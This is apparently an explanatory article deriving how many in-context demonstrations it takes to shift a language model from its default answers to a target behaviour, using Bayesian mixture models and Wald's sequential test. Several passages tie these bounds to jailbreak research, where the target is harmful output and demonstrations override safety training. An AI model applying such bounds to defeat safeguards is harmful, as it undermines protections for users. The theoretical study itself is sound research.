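# How many demonstrations it takes to shift a language model's behaviour from one output distribution to another

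## What it means to shift a model's behaviour with demonstrations

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every word or word-piece that could come next. Training sets its weights, the numbers it uses to compute those probabilities. After training, the usual way to change the model's behaviour is to change its prompt, the text it has to continue. In-context learning is a change in a model's outputs that comes from the prompt, with the weights fixed. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI. The prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", although the prompt contains no instruction to give a nationality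 and "a physicist" would also have been correct.

The lines about Einstein and Gandhi are demonstrations. A demonstration, or shot, is one worked input and output placed in the prompt before the real query, and k is the number of demonstrations. This number matters in practice because each demonstration lengthens the prompt and someone has to supply it, which is a burden for long tasks, as Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) point out in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*. It also matters because enough examples of a different behaviour in a long context may override a behaviour the model learned in training.

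Suppose a questionnaire about daily habits gives statements such as "I like to be up before sunrise" and asks whether the model would say them, yes or no. With no demonstrations, the model answers yes to one such item in ten. The demonstrations are k other items placed before the query, with the answers of an early riser, nearly all of them yes. After enough of these, the model also answers yes. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments of this form on real models, with 0 to 128 answered items before each query, and measures the result using the probabilities that the model gave to the words Yes and No. In its questionnaires, yes is the answer that matches the trait for half the items and no for the other half, so a general drift towards yes is not mistaken for the trait. In the example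 here, the early riser always leans towards yes, to keep the arithmetic short.

### Two distributions and the weight between them

The default distribution, A, is the distribution of answers the model gives without demonstrations. The demonstrations are drawn from the target distribution, B. In the example, yes has probability 0.1 under A and 0.9 under B. Since both answers are possible under either distribution, a shift from A to B changes how often the model gives each answer, and a single answer cannot establish that the shift has happened.

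Most of the theory rests on an assumption about how a model gets from A to B. The mixture model treats the model's output distribution as a weighted sum of A and B, and lets the prompt change the weights through Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence. The share of B before any demonstration is the prior weight, λ. (Strictly, the model's answers without demonstrations then contain a little of B already. With λ at 0.01 the yes-rate is 0.108 instead of 0.1, a difference small enough to ignore.)

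Xie and colleagues explain this behaviour by the text a next-word predictor is trained on. Documents come in different kinds, and a model continues a document better if it first infers which kind it is. Xie and colleagues call the hidden kind a latent concept and model the training text as a mixture of such concepts. The model then treats a prompt full of demonstrations as one more document whose kind it has to infer. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) expresses the same idea as a list of tasks, each with a prior probability and its own probability for every possible example. In the simplest case, the list contains only two tasks, A and B.

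With λ = 0.01, the odds on B start at 1 to 99. A demonstration that answers yes is nine times as likely under B as under A (0.9 against 0.1), so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds by nine. One yes raises the weight on B to about 8%, a second to 45%, a third to 88% and a fourth to 98.5%. The model's yes-rate starts at 0.11 and rises to 0.17, 0.46, 0.80 and 0.89. Most of that change falls between the first demonstration and the third, which gives the S-shaped curve that recurs in the experimental literature. A demonstration that answers no divides the odds by nine, cancelling one yes.

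Multiplication becomes addition on a logarithmic scale. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the weight on B to the weight on A, and after k demonstrations they are

log-odds = log(λ / (1 − λ)) + the sum, over the k demonstrations, of log(probability under B / probability under A).

The prior weight λ sets the starting log-odds (−4.6 when λ is 0.01), and the demonstrations determine how far they move from there. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) divides the log-odds the same way, but its starting term also includes the effects of the query and any written instruction.

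### The evidence in one demonstration

The evidence per demonstration, Δ, is the logarithm of the ratio of the demonstration's probability under B to its probability under A. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and one nat multiplies the odds of B by about 2.7. In the example, a yes provides log 9, or 2.20 nats, and a no provides −2.20. The simplest theorem assumes that every demonstration provides at least some fixed positive amount, which holds if somebody picks only demonstrations that answer yes. If the demonstrations are a random sample of an early riser's answers, one in ten is a no, which favours A, so the relevant quantity is the average evidence per demonstration.

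That average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of B from A, written D and usually shortened to KL divergence. To compute it, take each possible answer, multiply its probability under B by the log of its probability under B over its probability under A, and add up:

D = 0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.1) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 1.76 nats.

Now let the two distributions lie closer together, with B answering yes at a rate of 0.6 and A at 0.4:

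D = 0.6 × log(0.6 / 0.4) + 0.4 × log(0.4 / 0.6) ≈ 0.08 nats.

From the first case to the second, the difference in yes-rates falls by a factor of four, from 0.8 to 0.2, while the evidence per demonstration falls by a factor of about 22. A typical demonstration multiplies the odds on B by 5.8 in the first case but by only about 1.08 in the second. Behaviours that differ only slightly therefore take many demonstrations to tell apart.

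D also depends on its direction. If the probability of "yes" is 1% under A and 50% under B, the divergence of B from A is 1.61 nats, and that of A from B is 0.64 nats. Each demonstration sampled from B provides an average of 1.61 nats of evidence for B over A.

In the questionnaire, only the answers provide evidence, because A and B face the same items. In other tasks, the inputs and format can provide evidence too. The Stanford AI Lab's plain-language account of the work of Xie and colleagues lists the kind of input, the set of possible outputs, the format, and the pairing of inputs with outputs as separate sources of evidence about the task. It also describes noise from the jumps between demonstrations. Because demonstrations are independent, a prompt moves between them in a way that ordinary text seldom does, and these jumps are improbable under every concept. The proof by Xie and colleagues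 requires the divergence within each demonstration to exceed the error from these jumps. A D computed from answer rates alone is therefore an idealised figure for what a real model extracts.

A written instruction can replace some demonstrations by raising the initial weight on B. Suppose a sentence such as "answer as an early riser" raises that weight from 0.01 to 0.5. This increases the log odds of B by 4.6 nats, which would otherwise take between two and three demonstrations when D is 1.76, or 57 when D is 0.08. Nguyen and colleagues quantify this equivalence for a different task, predicting numbers with a linear rule that has five unknown coefficients. For an ideal Bayesian predictor, a description that narrowly constrains the coefficients is equivalent to about 106 demonstrations if it is certain to describe the right task. If there is a one in ten chance that it describes some other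 task, it is equivalent to only 4.7 before the predictor sees any demonstrations.

### Three different counts

"How many demonstrations does it take?" has at least three answers, and papers differ in which one they give.

The crossover count, k50, is the number of demonstrations at which A and B have equal weight and the log-odds are zero. Bigelow and colleagues call it N* and predict it from fitted curves. In the running example, yes also becomes likelier than no at this point, because 0.1 and 0.9 are equally far from one half. With other rates, the two points can differ. If B said yes at a rate of 0.6 and A at 0.1, the weight on B would have to exceed 80% before yes became the likelier answer. Bigelow and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the probability of the matching answer equals the weight on the target.

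At the crossover, the model's behaviour is still far from the target. With equal weights, the model in the example says yes half the time, while an early riser says yes nine times in ten. A stricter requirement is that the model's expected score differ from B's by at most a tolerance, ε. The score can be any measure of the answers, here the rate of yes. (When the score measures harm, the term in the literature is "tolerated risk".) With ε = 0.05, the weight on B has to reach about 94%, which takes 2.7 nats more than reaching the crossover.

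A trained network only approximates the ideal predictor that the mixture model describes, so it may never get within a small tolerance of the target distribution, however many demonstrations it gets. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) prove in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* that the distance to the target shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations, down to a remainder that reflects the network's approximation error. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) likewise separates the trained network's error from the error in identifying the task.

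At the average rate of evidence, five random demonstrations from the early riser would be enough to bring the model within 0.05 of the target. But a single no among the five leaves the log-odds too low, and all five answers are yes only 59% of the time. The failure probability, δ, is the chance that a random set of k demonstrations does not achieve the tolerance. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) uses both ε and δ in one definition. It requires that, given enough training text, there is a number of demonstrations beyond which the model's error rate is within ε of the best attainable rate with probability at least 1 − δ. Sets of equal size can also differ in effect because of the order of the demonstrations, as Xie and colleagues found in small trained models.

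For the questionnaire, with λ = 0.01, the mixture model gives these counts:

| Condition | Yes-rates 0.1 and 0.9 | Yes-rates 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on A and B, at average evidence | 3 | 57 |
| Within 0.05 of the target's yes-rate, at average evidence | 5 | 71 |
| Within 0.05 of the target's yes-rate in at least 90% of random sets | 8 | about 150 |

For the close pair, the count more than doubles from the middle row to the last. Each answer there carries little evidence, and nearly as many answers point to the wrong distribution as to the right one, so the total fluctuates a lot before the average trend outweighs the noise. For this reason alone, a figure for k given without ε and δ can be off by a factor of two or three.

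### Selecting a behaviour and learning one

Everything so far assumes that the model already learned B in training. Text on the internet contains plenty of people who like mornings, so the demonstrations only have to indicate that the model should answer as they would. Wies and colleagues conclude that in their setting in-context learning "is more about identifying the task than about learning it". Their guarantee requires every task's prior weight to be above some positive minimum.

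A questionnaire might count yes as the right answer whenever the statement has an even number of letters. If the model has no such behaviour, the prior weight λ is zero, so the log-odds start at minus infinity and no finite amount of evidence moves them. Tong and colleagues likewise say that a task with zero prior weight cannot be selected directly. The bounds on k therefore apply only to selecting a behaviour the model already has.

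Language models seem both to recognise tasks from demonstrations and to learn new mappings from them. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) separated the two abilities in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, using 16 text-classification datasets and three families of models that are now several generations old. In one condition they gave the demonstrations random labels, so that a model could recognise the task (sentiment analysis, say) but could not learn from the pairing of texts with labels. With eight such demonstrations, the smallest GPT-3 model still scored about 10 points above chance, and neither more demonstrations nor larger models improved much on that. In another condition they replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, assigned afresh for every prompt, so that a model had to learn the mapping from the demonstrations. Small models gained little from additional demonstrations,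 while large ones improved steadily. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate as they were with the true labels. A follow-up, *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025), attributes the two abilities to different attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another.

The experiment leaves unclear where selecting a familiar task ends and learning a new one begins. Pan and colleagues concede that a model that handles arbitrary labels may be matching the pattern to something in its training data, in which case the apparent learning would be an advanced form of recognition. The Stanford AI Lab discusses a case in which GPT-3 picked up a mapping from sports to animals and from vegetables to sports almost perfectly. The lab suggests that the model might have combined familiar operations,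 such as permuting a set of labels. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) puts such combinations in a separate category, between choosing a familiar task and inferring an unfamiliar rule.

The number of demonstrations needed depends heavily on whether the prior weight λ is tiny or zero. If λ is one in a million, the crossover comes at 8 demonstrations for the early riser and 171 for the close pair, and both fit into a modern prompt. If λ is exactly zero, the mixture model has no crossover. Nobody can read λ directly from a real model, so Bigelow and colleagues, like others, estimate it from how the answers change as k grows.

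## The basic bound: gap, prior weight and tolerance

Replacing the numbers with symbols in the calculation behind the early riser's counts gives an upper limit on the number of demonstrations needed to shift a model from any default distribution A to any target distribution B, provided the two differ by at least a fixed amount. The proof uses only Bayes' rule and logarithms.

### Deriving the bound

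Under the mixture model, the probability that the model gives to a text is

P(text) = λ · B(text) + (1 − λ) · A(text).

The text here is the whole sequence of demonstrations, query and answer. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that the assumption applies to this whole sequence rather than to the single response. The model behaves as if somebody had chosen A or B once, before the first word, and had written everything from that distribution. If somebody chose again for each answer, the earlier answers would contain no information about the next one, and the weight on B would stay at λ however long the prompt became.

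Call the demonstrations d. By Bayes' rule, the weight on B after the model has processed them is

w = λB(d) / (λB(d) + (1 − λ)A(d)),

and the model answers the query from the mixture w · B + (1 − w) · A. The only part of this formula that depends on the demonstrations is the likelihood ratio, B(d)/A(d).

The likelihood ratio splits into one factor per demonstration if two conditions hold. The queries must be equally likely under A and B, so that they cancel out of the ratio. And under each distribution, the probability of an answer must depend only on its own query, whatever demonstrations came before. What remains for each demonstration is the probability of its answer under B divided by the probability of its answer under A. If the log of that factor is at least Δ every time, then k demonstrations add at least kΔ to the log-odds, which means that they multiply the odds on B by at least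 e^(kΔ). The weight left on A is then at most

1 − w ≤ ((1 − λ)/λ) · e^(−kΔ).

It remains to turn a weight into a difference in behaviour. Take any score between 0 and 1, such as the rate of yes. The model's expected score is w times B's score plus (1 − w) times A's score, so its distance from B's score is (1 − w) times the gap between the two scores. That gap is at most 1, so the distance is at most 1 − w. The model is therefore within the tolerance ε as soon as the right-hand side of the inequality above is no larger than ε. Taking logarithms gives

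k ≥ (1/Δ) · ( ln((1 − λ)/λ) + ln(1/ε) ).

The first term in the bracket is the evidence needed to give A and B equal weight. The second is the further evidence needed to reduce the weight on A to the tolerance. Dividing by Δ converts the total from nats into a number of demonstrations.

### The theorem of Wei and colleagues

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, prove a slightly looser version. Their Theorem 4.5 states that the model's score comes within ε of the target's score if

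k ≥ (1/Δ) · ( ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε) ).

The paper is about safety training, so B there is a distribution of harmful answers, A is a distribution of safe ones and the score measures harm. The algebra does not depend on that reading. The theorem also has a mirror image for demonstrations answered as A would answer them. They bring the model within ε of A's score if

k ≥ (1/Δ) · ( ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε) ).

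The theorem has 1/λ where the bound derived above has (1 − λ)/λ, which makes almost no difference when λ is small. It also has an extra ln 2, which adds 0.69/Δ demonstrations and is unnecessary in the direct argument for a score between 0 and 1.

One of the theorem's three assumptions is that each query is equally likely under A and B, whatever text precedes it. The questionnaire meets this condition. In tasks where the inputs also provide evidence, the theorem omits that evidence.

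Another assumption is that context does not affect either distribution on its own. An early riser who has answered ten items answers the eleventh with the same probabilities as if it had come first. The demonstrations then affect behaviour only by changing the weights, so their evidence adds up. *Blink of an eye* (2025), a general theory of generative models with a part on in-context learning, makes the same assumption. But it measures the gap by the Hellinger distance, which depends on how much two distributions overlap and, unlike the KL divergence, is the same in both directions.

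The remaining assumption is the minimum gap, Δ. For every query, the log probability of B's most likely answer must be more than Δ higher under B than under A, and the same must hold with A and B exchanged. Wei and colleagues sample the queries at random but always use B's most likely answer in the demonstrations, so every demonstration is evidence for B over A. The theorem therefore holds for every set of k such demonstrations and contains no failure probability δ.

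In the questionnaire, this selection means that every demonstration is a yes answer, which reduces the number needed. With λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the theorem gives 4 demonstrations for yes-rates of 0.1 and 0.9, and 21 for yes-rates of 0.4 and 0.6. Random samples of the target's answers needed 8 and about 150, respectively, to succeed nine times in ten.

Taking the minimum over all queries makes the assumption strict. If the questionnaire included one item on which early risers and the default model agree, such as "I brush my teeth every day", the answer yes would be equally likely under both distributions. The log ratio for that item would be zero, so no positive Δ would satisfy the assumption. The theorem would then give no bound, although one uninformative item among twenty would hardly slow the model down. But the derivation uses Δ only to guarantee enough total evidence, so the result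 holds for any set of demonstrations whose total evidence reaches ln((1 − λ)/λ) + ln(1/ε), however unevenly it is spread.

### A version that counts sentences

Theorem 1 of Wolf and colleagues has nearly the same form. They write α for the prior weight of the target and β for the gap, and the length they obtain is

(1/β) · ( log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4 ).

This is the number of sentences, not demonstrations. The prompt in the theorem is running text in the style of the target, not divided into queries and answers. Comparing the two formulas therefore requires knowing the length of a demonstration. If an answer has four sentences and each provides 0.5 nats on average, a demonstration provides 2 nats, and the number of demonstrations is a quarter of the number of sentences.

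The gap β is a condition on the KL divergence. After a text of any number of sentences sampled from B, the next sentence sampled from B must have a higher log-probability under B than under A, by more than β nats on average. Because this is an average, single sentences may favour A, whereas the minimum gap of Wei and colleagues doesn't allow this. The condition also accounts for context, because both probabilities are conditional on the preceding text.

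Allowing for context makes the theorem apply much more widely. Wolf and colleagues explain that any language model is trivially a mixture, because one can attribute its training text to many sources and sort them into two groups, A and B. Each group is itself a mixture, and a prompt changes the weights within the groups as well as between them, so a group's answers depend on what came before. Suppose B consists of farmers who rise early all year and teachers who do so only in term time. Demonstrations from farmers raise the farmers' share of B, which changes B's answer to an item about July. This breaks the assumption that context leaves each distribution unchanged, except where all the sources in a group agree, but it need not break the condition on β. The mixture is therefore a weak assumption, but the theorem also makes a strong one, that the two groups' distributions keep differing by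 at least a fixed amount per sentence however long the prompt grows.

The proof sums the expected evidence from each sentence to show that a text of n sentences sampled from B provides more than nβ nats on average. At least one text must therefore provide that much, and this text serves as the prompt. The theorem therefore guarantees only that a suitable prompt of the stated length exists, not that a given sample will be suitable. A separate theorem by Wolf and colleagues covers random samples but requires longer prompts.

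The constants log 4 and ln 2 differ because the two formulas use different scoring scales. Wolf and colleagues score each sentence from −1 to +1, so scores can differ by up to 2, and a tolerance of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 corresponds to 0.1 on theirs. With that conversion, log 4 + log(1/0.1) equals ln 2 + ln(1/0.05), and the two formulas give the same number whenever β equals Δ. Both bounds are also looser than necessary by the same amount. Wolf and colleagues choose a prompt for which the ratio of A's probability to B's is below αε/4. By their own inequality, this puts the model within ε/2 of the target, twice as close as the theorem requires. A ratio of αε/2 would have been enough and would have replaced log 4 with log 2.

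### The exact count

An upper bound invites the question of how far above the true number it lies. If every demonstration provides exactly Δ nats, the question has an exact answer, because the log-odds after k demonstrations are exactly ln(λ/(1 − λ)) + kΔ. Take the least favourable score, one that is 1 for every answer from B and 0 for every answer from A. The model is within ε of the target when the weight on B is at least 1 − ε, which means log-odds of at least ln((1 − ε)/ε). The smallest sufficient number is therefore

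k = [ ln((1 − λ)/λ) + ln((1 − ε)/ε) ] / Δ,

rounded up. If the scores of A and B differ by some smaller amount g, the ε in this formula becomes ε/g. The crossover count k50 is the first term alone, divided by Δ.

With a prior weight of one in a thousand, a tolerance of 0.05 and one nat per demonstration, the exact formula gives (6.91 + 2.94)/1 = 9.85, so 10 demonstrations are needed. The theorem of Wei and colleagues gives 0.69 + 6.91 + 3.00 = 10.60, so 11. The weight on B is 2% after three demonstrations, 13% after five, 52% after seven (the crossover), 89% after nine and 96% after ten. With a tenth of the evidence per demonstration, every count before rounding is ten times as large.

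| Prior weight λ | Tolerance ε | Evidence Δ (nats) | Crossover | Exact count | Theorem of Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 1 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 70 | 99 | 106 |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 1 | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 93 | 122 | 129 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 1 | 7 | 13 | 13 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 70 | 123 | 129 |

The number of demonstrations required depends on the prior weight λ and the tolerance only through their logarithms, but it is inversely proportional to Δ, the evidence per demonstration. Making λ ten times smaller adds ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats to the evidence required, which is 2.3/Δ demonstrations, or two or three when Δ is 1 and 23 when Δ is 0.1. Making the tolerance ten times stricter adds almost the same amount. Dividing Δ by ten raises a count of 10 demonstrations to 99. An error in the estimate of Δ therefore changes the predicted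 k far more than an error of the same proportion in the estimate of λ.

Wolf and colleagues remark that a behaviour with a smaller prior weight may still need a shorter prompt if it is easier to distinguish. In the exact formula, a target with a prior weight of one in a million and 2 nats per demonstration takes 9 demonstrations, while the target in the first row of the table, with a prior weight of one in a thousand and 1 nat per demonstration, takes 10. How often a model shows a behaviour without any prompt is therefore, by itself, a poor guide to how many demonstrations are needed to bring it out.

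If somebody draws n answers to the query and keeps the one least like B, the number of demonstrations needed also grows logarithmically with n. A single answer from A can spoil the result, and the chance of drawing at least one is at most n times the weight on A. That weight therefore has to be n times smaller than for a single draw, which takes a further ln n nats. Wolf and colleagues prove this as a separate theorem, with log n added inside the bracket. Choosing from 100 answers adds 4.6/Δ demonstrations, the same as a prior weight 100 times smaller.

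The formulas also give the weight left on A after any number of demonstrations k. It follows a logistic curve, the S-shape from the early riser's example turned upside down, with its midpoint at the crossover. Wolf and colleagues derive the same curve for the behaviour score, and another for the KL divergence of the prompted model from B, which measures how far the model still is from the target. The divergence is at most −ln w. For the first row of the table, this upper bound is 6.9 nats with no demonstrations, 3.9 after three, 0.65 after seven and 0.04 after ten. It falls by almost Δ per demonstration at first, then flattens near zero. Its starting height depends on the prior weight and its initial slope on the evidence per demonstration, so an experimenter who can measure the curve can estimate both.

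### Where the bound is loose

In the table, the theorem's bound exceeds the exact count by at most seven demonstrations. Before rounding, the difference is [ln 2 − ln(1 − λ) − ln(1 − ε)]/Δ, which is close to 0.7/Δ when λ and ε are both small.

The bound is much looser in the opposite direction. Suppose the model with λ = 0.001 gets demonstrations answered as A would answer them, with Δ = 1 and ε = 0.05. The bound is 0.69 + 0.001 + 3.00 = 3.69, which means 4 demonstrations, or 37 if Δ is 0.1. But the model needs none, because it has a weight of 0.999 on A before it gets any demonstration, and its score is already within 0.001 of A's. The exact formula for this direction gives −6.91 + 2.94 = −3.96 nats, which means the model could receive almost 4 nats of evidence for B and still be within the tolerance of A.

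The loss occurs where the proof simplifies the prior odds. The prior odds of B against A are λ/(1 − λ), about one in a thousand, but the theorem replaces them with 1/(1 − λ), about one, which loses 6.9 nats. In the forward direction, the same simplification replaces (1 − λ)/λ with 1/λ and loses almost nothing.

Wei and colleagues note that ln(1/(1 − λ)) may be far smaller than ln(1/λ) when λ is close to zero, and conclude that returning a model to its default takes fewer demonstrations than moving it away. They are right about which direction takes fewer, but the size of the number in this example is an artefact, because nearly all of it comes from ln 2 and ln(1/ε), which are present whether or not the model has moved. A count for the reverse direction is informative only when earlier text in the prompt has already shifted the weight towards B.

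### A lower limit

The results so far give a sufficient number of demonstrations, but far fewer could be enough. Wolf and colleagues note that prompts shorter than theirs may exist. Proving a matching lower bound in the mixture model requires also assuming a maximum on the evidence that a demonstration can provide.

Let that maximum be M nats. After k demonstrations the log-odds are at most ln(λ/(1 − λ)) + kM. With the least favourable score, the model is within ε of the target only if the log-odds reach ln((1 − ε)/ε), so

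k ≥ [ ln((1 − λ)/λ) + ln((1 − ε)/ε) ] / M.

This is the exact count with M in place of Δ. If every demonstration provides between 0.5 and 2 nats, then a prior weight of 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.05 require at least 5 demonstrations, and 20 are always enough. In the mixture model, the required number therefore grows with ln(1/λ) whichever demonstrations are chosen, as long as M is finite.

For the questionnaire with yes-rates of 0.1 and 0.9, M is 2.20 nats, the evidence from a single yes. Coming within 0.05 of the early riser's yes-rate from λ = 0.01 takes 7.30 nats. Since 7.30/2.20 is about 3.3, at least four answered items are needed, and four are enough if all are answered yes. For yes-rates of 0.4 and 0.6, M is 0.41 nats and the minimum is 15 items, which are again enough if all are answered yes. The theorem's figure for that pair was higher, at 21, mainly because the theorem allows for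 a score gap of 1, while the actual gap is 0.2.

When λ is zero, the theorem's bound and the lower limit are both infinite, as they should be for a behaviour the model does not have. At the opposite extreme, if λ is positive, a single demonstration that is possible under B but impossible under A moves all the weight to B. In that case M is not finite. Language models give at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so their M is finite but can be large. One sentence in a language that A practically never uses could provide more evidence than dozens of yes-or-no answers.

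### The link to Wald's sequential test

The same arithmetic appears in Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed in the 1940s for an inspection problem. Observations arrive one at a time from one of two known distributions, and an observer wants to decide which as early as possible. The observer keeps a running sum of the log-likelihood ratios and stops when it crosses either of two thresholds, accepting one distribution at the upper threshold and the other at the lower. The running sum corresponds to the evidence that demonstrations add to the log-odds, and the upper threshold corresponds to the amount of evidence that the tolerance requires.

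The expected number of observations follows from Wald's lemma, which lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) set out. If the observations are independent and the decision to stop depends only on what the observer has seen so far, the expected sum at the stopping point equals the expected number of observations times the average contribution of one. When the observations come from B, that average is the KL divergence D. The threshold is the logarithm of the odds that the observer demands. If the sum ends close to the threshold, the expected number of observations is roughly the threshold divided by D.

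For the early riser the threshold is 7.30 nats and D is 1.76, which gives 4.2 demonstrations. The true average is 5, because the sum moves in steps of 2.20 nats and first passes the threshold at 8.79, and 8.79/1.76 is 5. For the pair with yes-rates of 0.4 and 0.6 the steps are small, so the approximation is better, giving 70 against a true average of 75. These averages are for adding random demonstrations one by one and stopping as soon as the model is within the tolerance. A prompt whose length is fixed in advance needs more demonstrations, to allow for unlucky samples.

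The prior weight also has a counterpart in the older theory. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes a version of the test in which each hypothesis has a prior probability. To accept one hypothesis over another, the likelihood ratio must exceed a threshold proportional to the prior probability of the rejected hypothesis divided by that of the accepted one. For accepting B over A, this ratio of priors is (1 − λ)/λ, the same factor as in the bound on k.

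In Wald's test, a high threshold protects against false alarms. If the threshold for accepting one distribution is a, data from the other will cross it with a probability of at most e^(−a). Bartroff and Tartakovsky call such inequalities very imprecise, since they ignore how far the sum overshoots, but the bound still shows the effect of a small prior weight. With λ = 0.001, the evidence has to reach 6.91 nats before A and B have equal weight, and a long text from A will reach that level by accident at most about once in a thousand cases. A model with a higher prior weight on B would need fewer demonstrations to move to B, but it would also move there by mistake more often.

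Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, when observations are independent and identically distributed, no other test with error rates as low as those of Wald's test needs fewer observations on average. The KL divergence therefore matters beyond the mixture model, because this limit applies to any method of reading the demonstrations. Even a neural network that does not use Bayes' rule needs at least as many random demonstrations, on average, to tell B from A as Wald's test does at the same error rates. The network may need more, and it may start out biased towards one of the two.

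People often write the demonstrations, and a person's answers will match neither the model's default nor its version of the target exactly. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses Wald's test to count how many tokens (words or word-pieces) it takes to tell a better language model from a worse one. The text there comes from a third source, and the average evidence per token is the source's divergence from one model minus its divergence from the other. For demonstrations, the average evidence for B is the writer's divergence from A minus the writer's divergence from B. If the person filling in the questionnaire says yes to 70% of the items instead of 90%, each answer provides an average of 0.88 nats for B, half of what a true early riser's answers would provide. Somebody who says yes to half of the items provides no evidence for B on average, although that is five times the default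 model's rate.

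## How the number changes when the assumptions are relaxed

The exact count in the basic bound assumes that every demonstration is equally informative. Random samples of the target's answers vary in how informative they are, which roughly doubles the number needed when the two distributions are close together. A misleading instruction usually adds only a fixed number of demonstrations. The increase is much larger if evidence accumulates more slowly than in proportion to the number of demonstrations, which can turn a count of ten into a hundred or several thousand.

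### Random demonstrations

After k random demonstrations from B, the total evidence has a mean of kD and a standard deviation of s√k, where D and s are the mean and standard deviation for a single demonstration. If the prompt is just long enough for the mean to reach the required total, it shifts the model's behaviour only about half the time. Because the mean grows faster than the standard deviation, a long enough prompt works almost every time.

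Take the pair with yes-rates of 0.6 and 0.4, a prior weight λ of 0.001 and a required weight of 95% on B, for which the log-odds have to rise by 9.85 nats, as before. Each yes adds 0.405 nats and each no subtracts as much, so D is 0.081 and s is 0.397. The average total reaches 9.85 nats at 122 demonstrations. For 95% of random sets to reach it, the mean has to clear the threshold by 1.645 standard deviations:

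kD − 1.645 · s√k = 9.85.

For 95% of sets to succeed, each needs about 250 demonstrations. The figure 1.645 comes from the normal approximation, which treats the total as following a bell curve. Requiring success in 99% of sets raises the count to about 330. With yes-rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the total is large enough on average at 6 demonstrations, and in 95% of sets at 11.

The doubling for the close pair would also appear at other rates, because the variance of the evidence from one demonstration is about 2D whenever two distributions lie close together (here the variance is 0.158 and 2D is 0.162). With that substitution, D and k appear in the equation only as the product kD, which has to reach about 20 nats for 95% reliability, compared with 9.85 on average. A pair with a D ten times smaller therefore needs ten times as many demonstrations, both on average and at 95% reliability. As the prior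 weight λ shrinks, the ratio of the 95% count to the average count falls, because a higher threshold takes more demonstrations to reach and their fluctuations partly cancel. With λ at one in a million, the close pair needs 207 demonstrations on average and about 360 for 95% reliability.

### A guarantee for finite samples

The normal approximation is not a proof, and the calculation above has only two candidate distributions and no cost for the joins between demonstrations. Wies and colleagues prove a guarantee for a mixture of many tasks over strings of tokens. Their central lemma concerns the likelihood ratio between any rival task and the target. With probability at least 1 − δ, this ratio is below a chosen level η once k is at least the larger of

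16 · T² · ln²(1/c₂) · ln(1/δ) / D²  and  2 · ln(1/η) / (D − 8 · ln(1/(c₁c₂))).

D is the KL divergence between the target and its nearest rival. T is the length of a demonstration in tokens, and c₂ is a minimum probability that every task must assign to every token in every context. Together, T and c₂ limit the evidence in one demonstration to T · ln(1/c₂) nats for or against the target.

The left-hand expression is the number of demonstrations needed for confidence. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sum of independent, bounded quantities can stray from its mean. With this many demonstrations, the total evidence is at least half its mean in all but a fraction δ of random sets. The right-hand expression sets the number needed for accuracy, and includes a factor of 2 because the confidence step guarantees only half the mean evidence.

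The subtracted term accounts for the unnatural form of the prompt. The constant c₁ measures how nearly independent two strings are when a newline separates them, and equals 1 if they are fully independent. The proof allows for an error of up to 4 · ln(1/(c₁c₂)) nats per demonstration, and the factor of 4 becomes 8 because only half of D is available to cover the error. This allowance also covers wrong labels, so the lemma holds even with random labels. In that case the inputs have to provide the evidence, which they could not do in the questionnaire.

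The prior weight enters when Wies and colleagues convert the likelihood ratio into a prediction. They need η to be as small as

margin · c₁² · c₂ᵀ · c₃ / 5,

where c₃ is the smallest prior weight of any task and the margin is the difference in probability, under the target, between the best answer and a competing one. Taking the logarithm of 1/η turns this product into a sum. One of its terms is ln(1/c₃), so the count depends on the prior weight in the same way as in the basic bound. Another is T · ln(1/c₂), which allows for a query that is itself very improbable under the target.

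These constants make the guarantee very conservative. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, c₂ cannot exceed 1/50,000, because the probabilities of all tokens add up to one. Suppose c₂ equals this maximum, demonstrations are 20 tokens long and fully independent, D is 100 nats, the margin is 0.5, the smallest prior weight is 0.001 and δ is 0.05. The accuracy expression then gives 34 demonstrations and the confidence expression gives 225. Under the basic bound, a single demonstration with 100 nats of evidence would be more than enough.

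The lemma also requires D to exceed 8 · ln(1/(c₁c₂)), because otherwise the denominator of the accuracy expression would not be positive. With 50,000 tokens, D must be at least 87 nats per demonstration. The early riser's answers provide 1.76 nats on average. Even if yes and no were the only tokens, D would have to exceed 18 nats, because a yes has a probability of just 0.1 under A. The paper's main theorem states this condition without the factor of 8, although its proof relies on the lemma that includes it.

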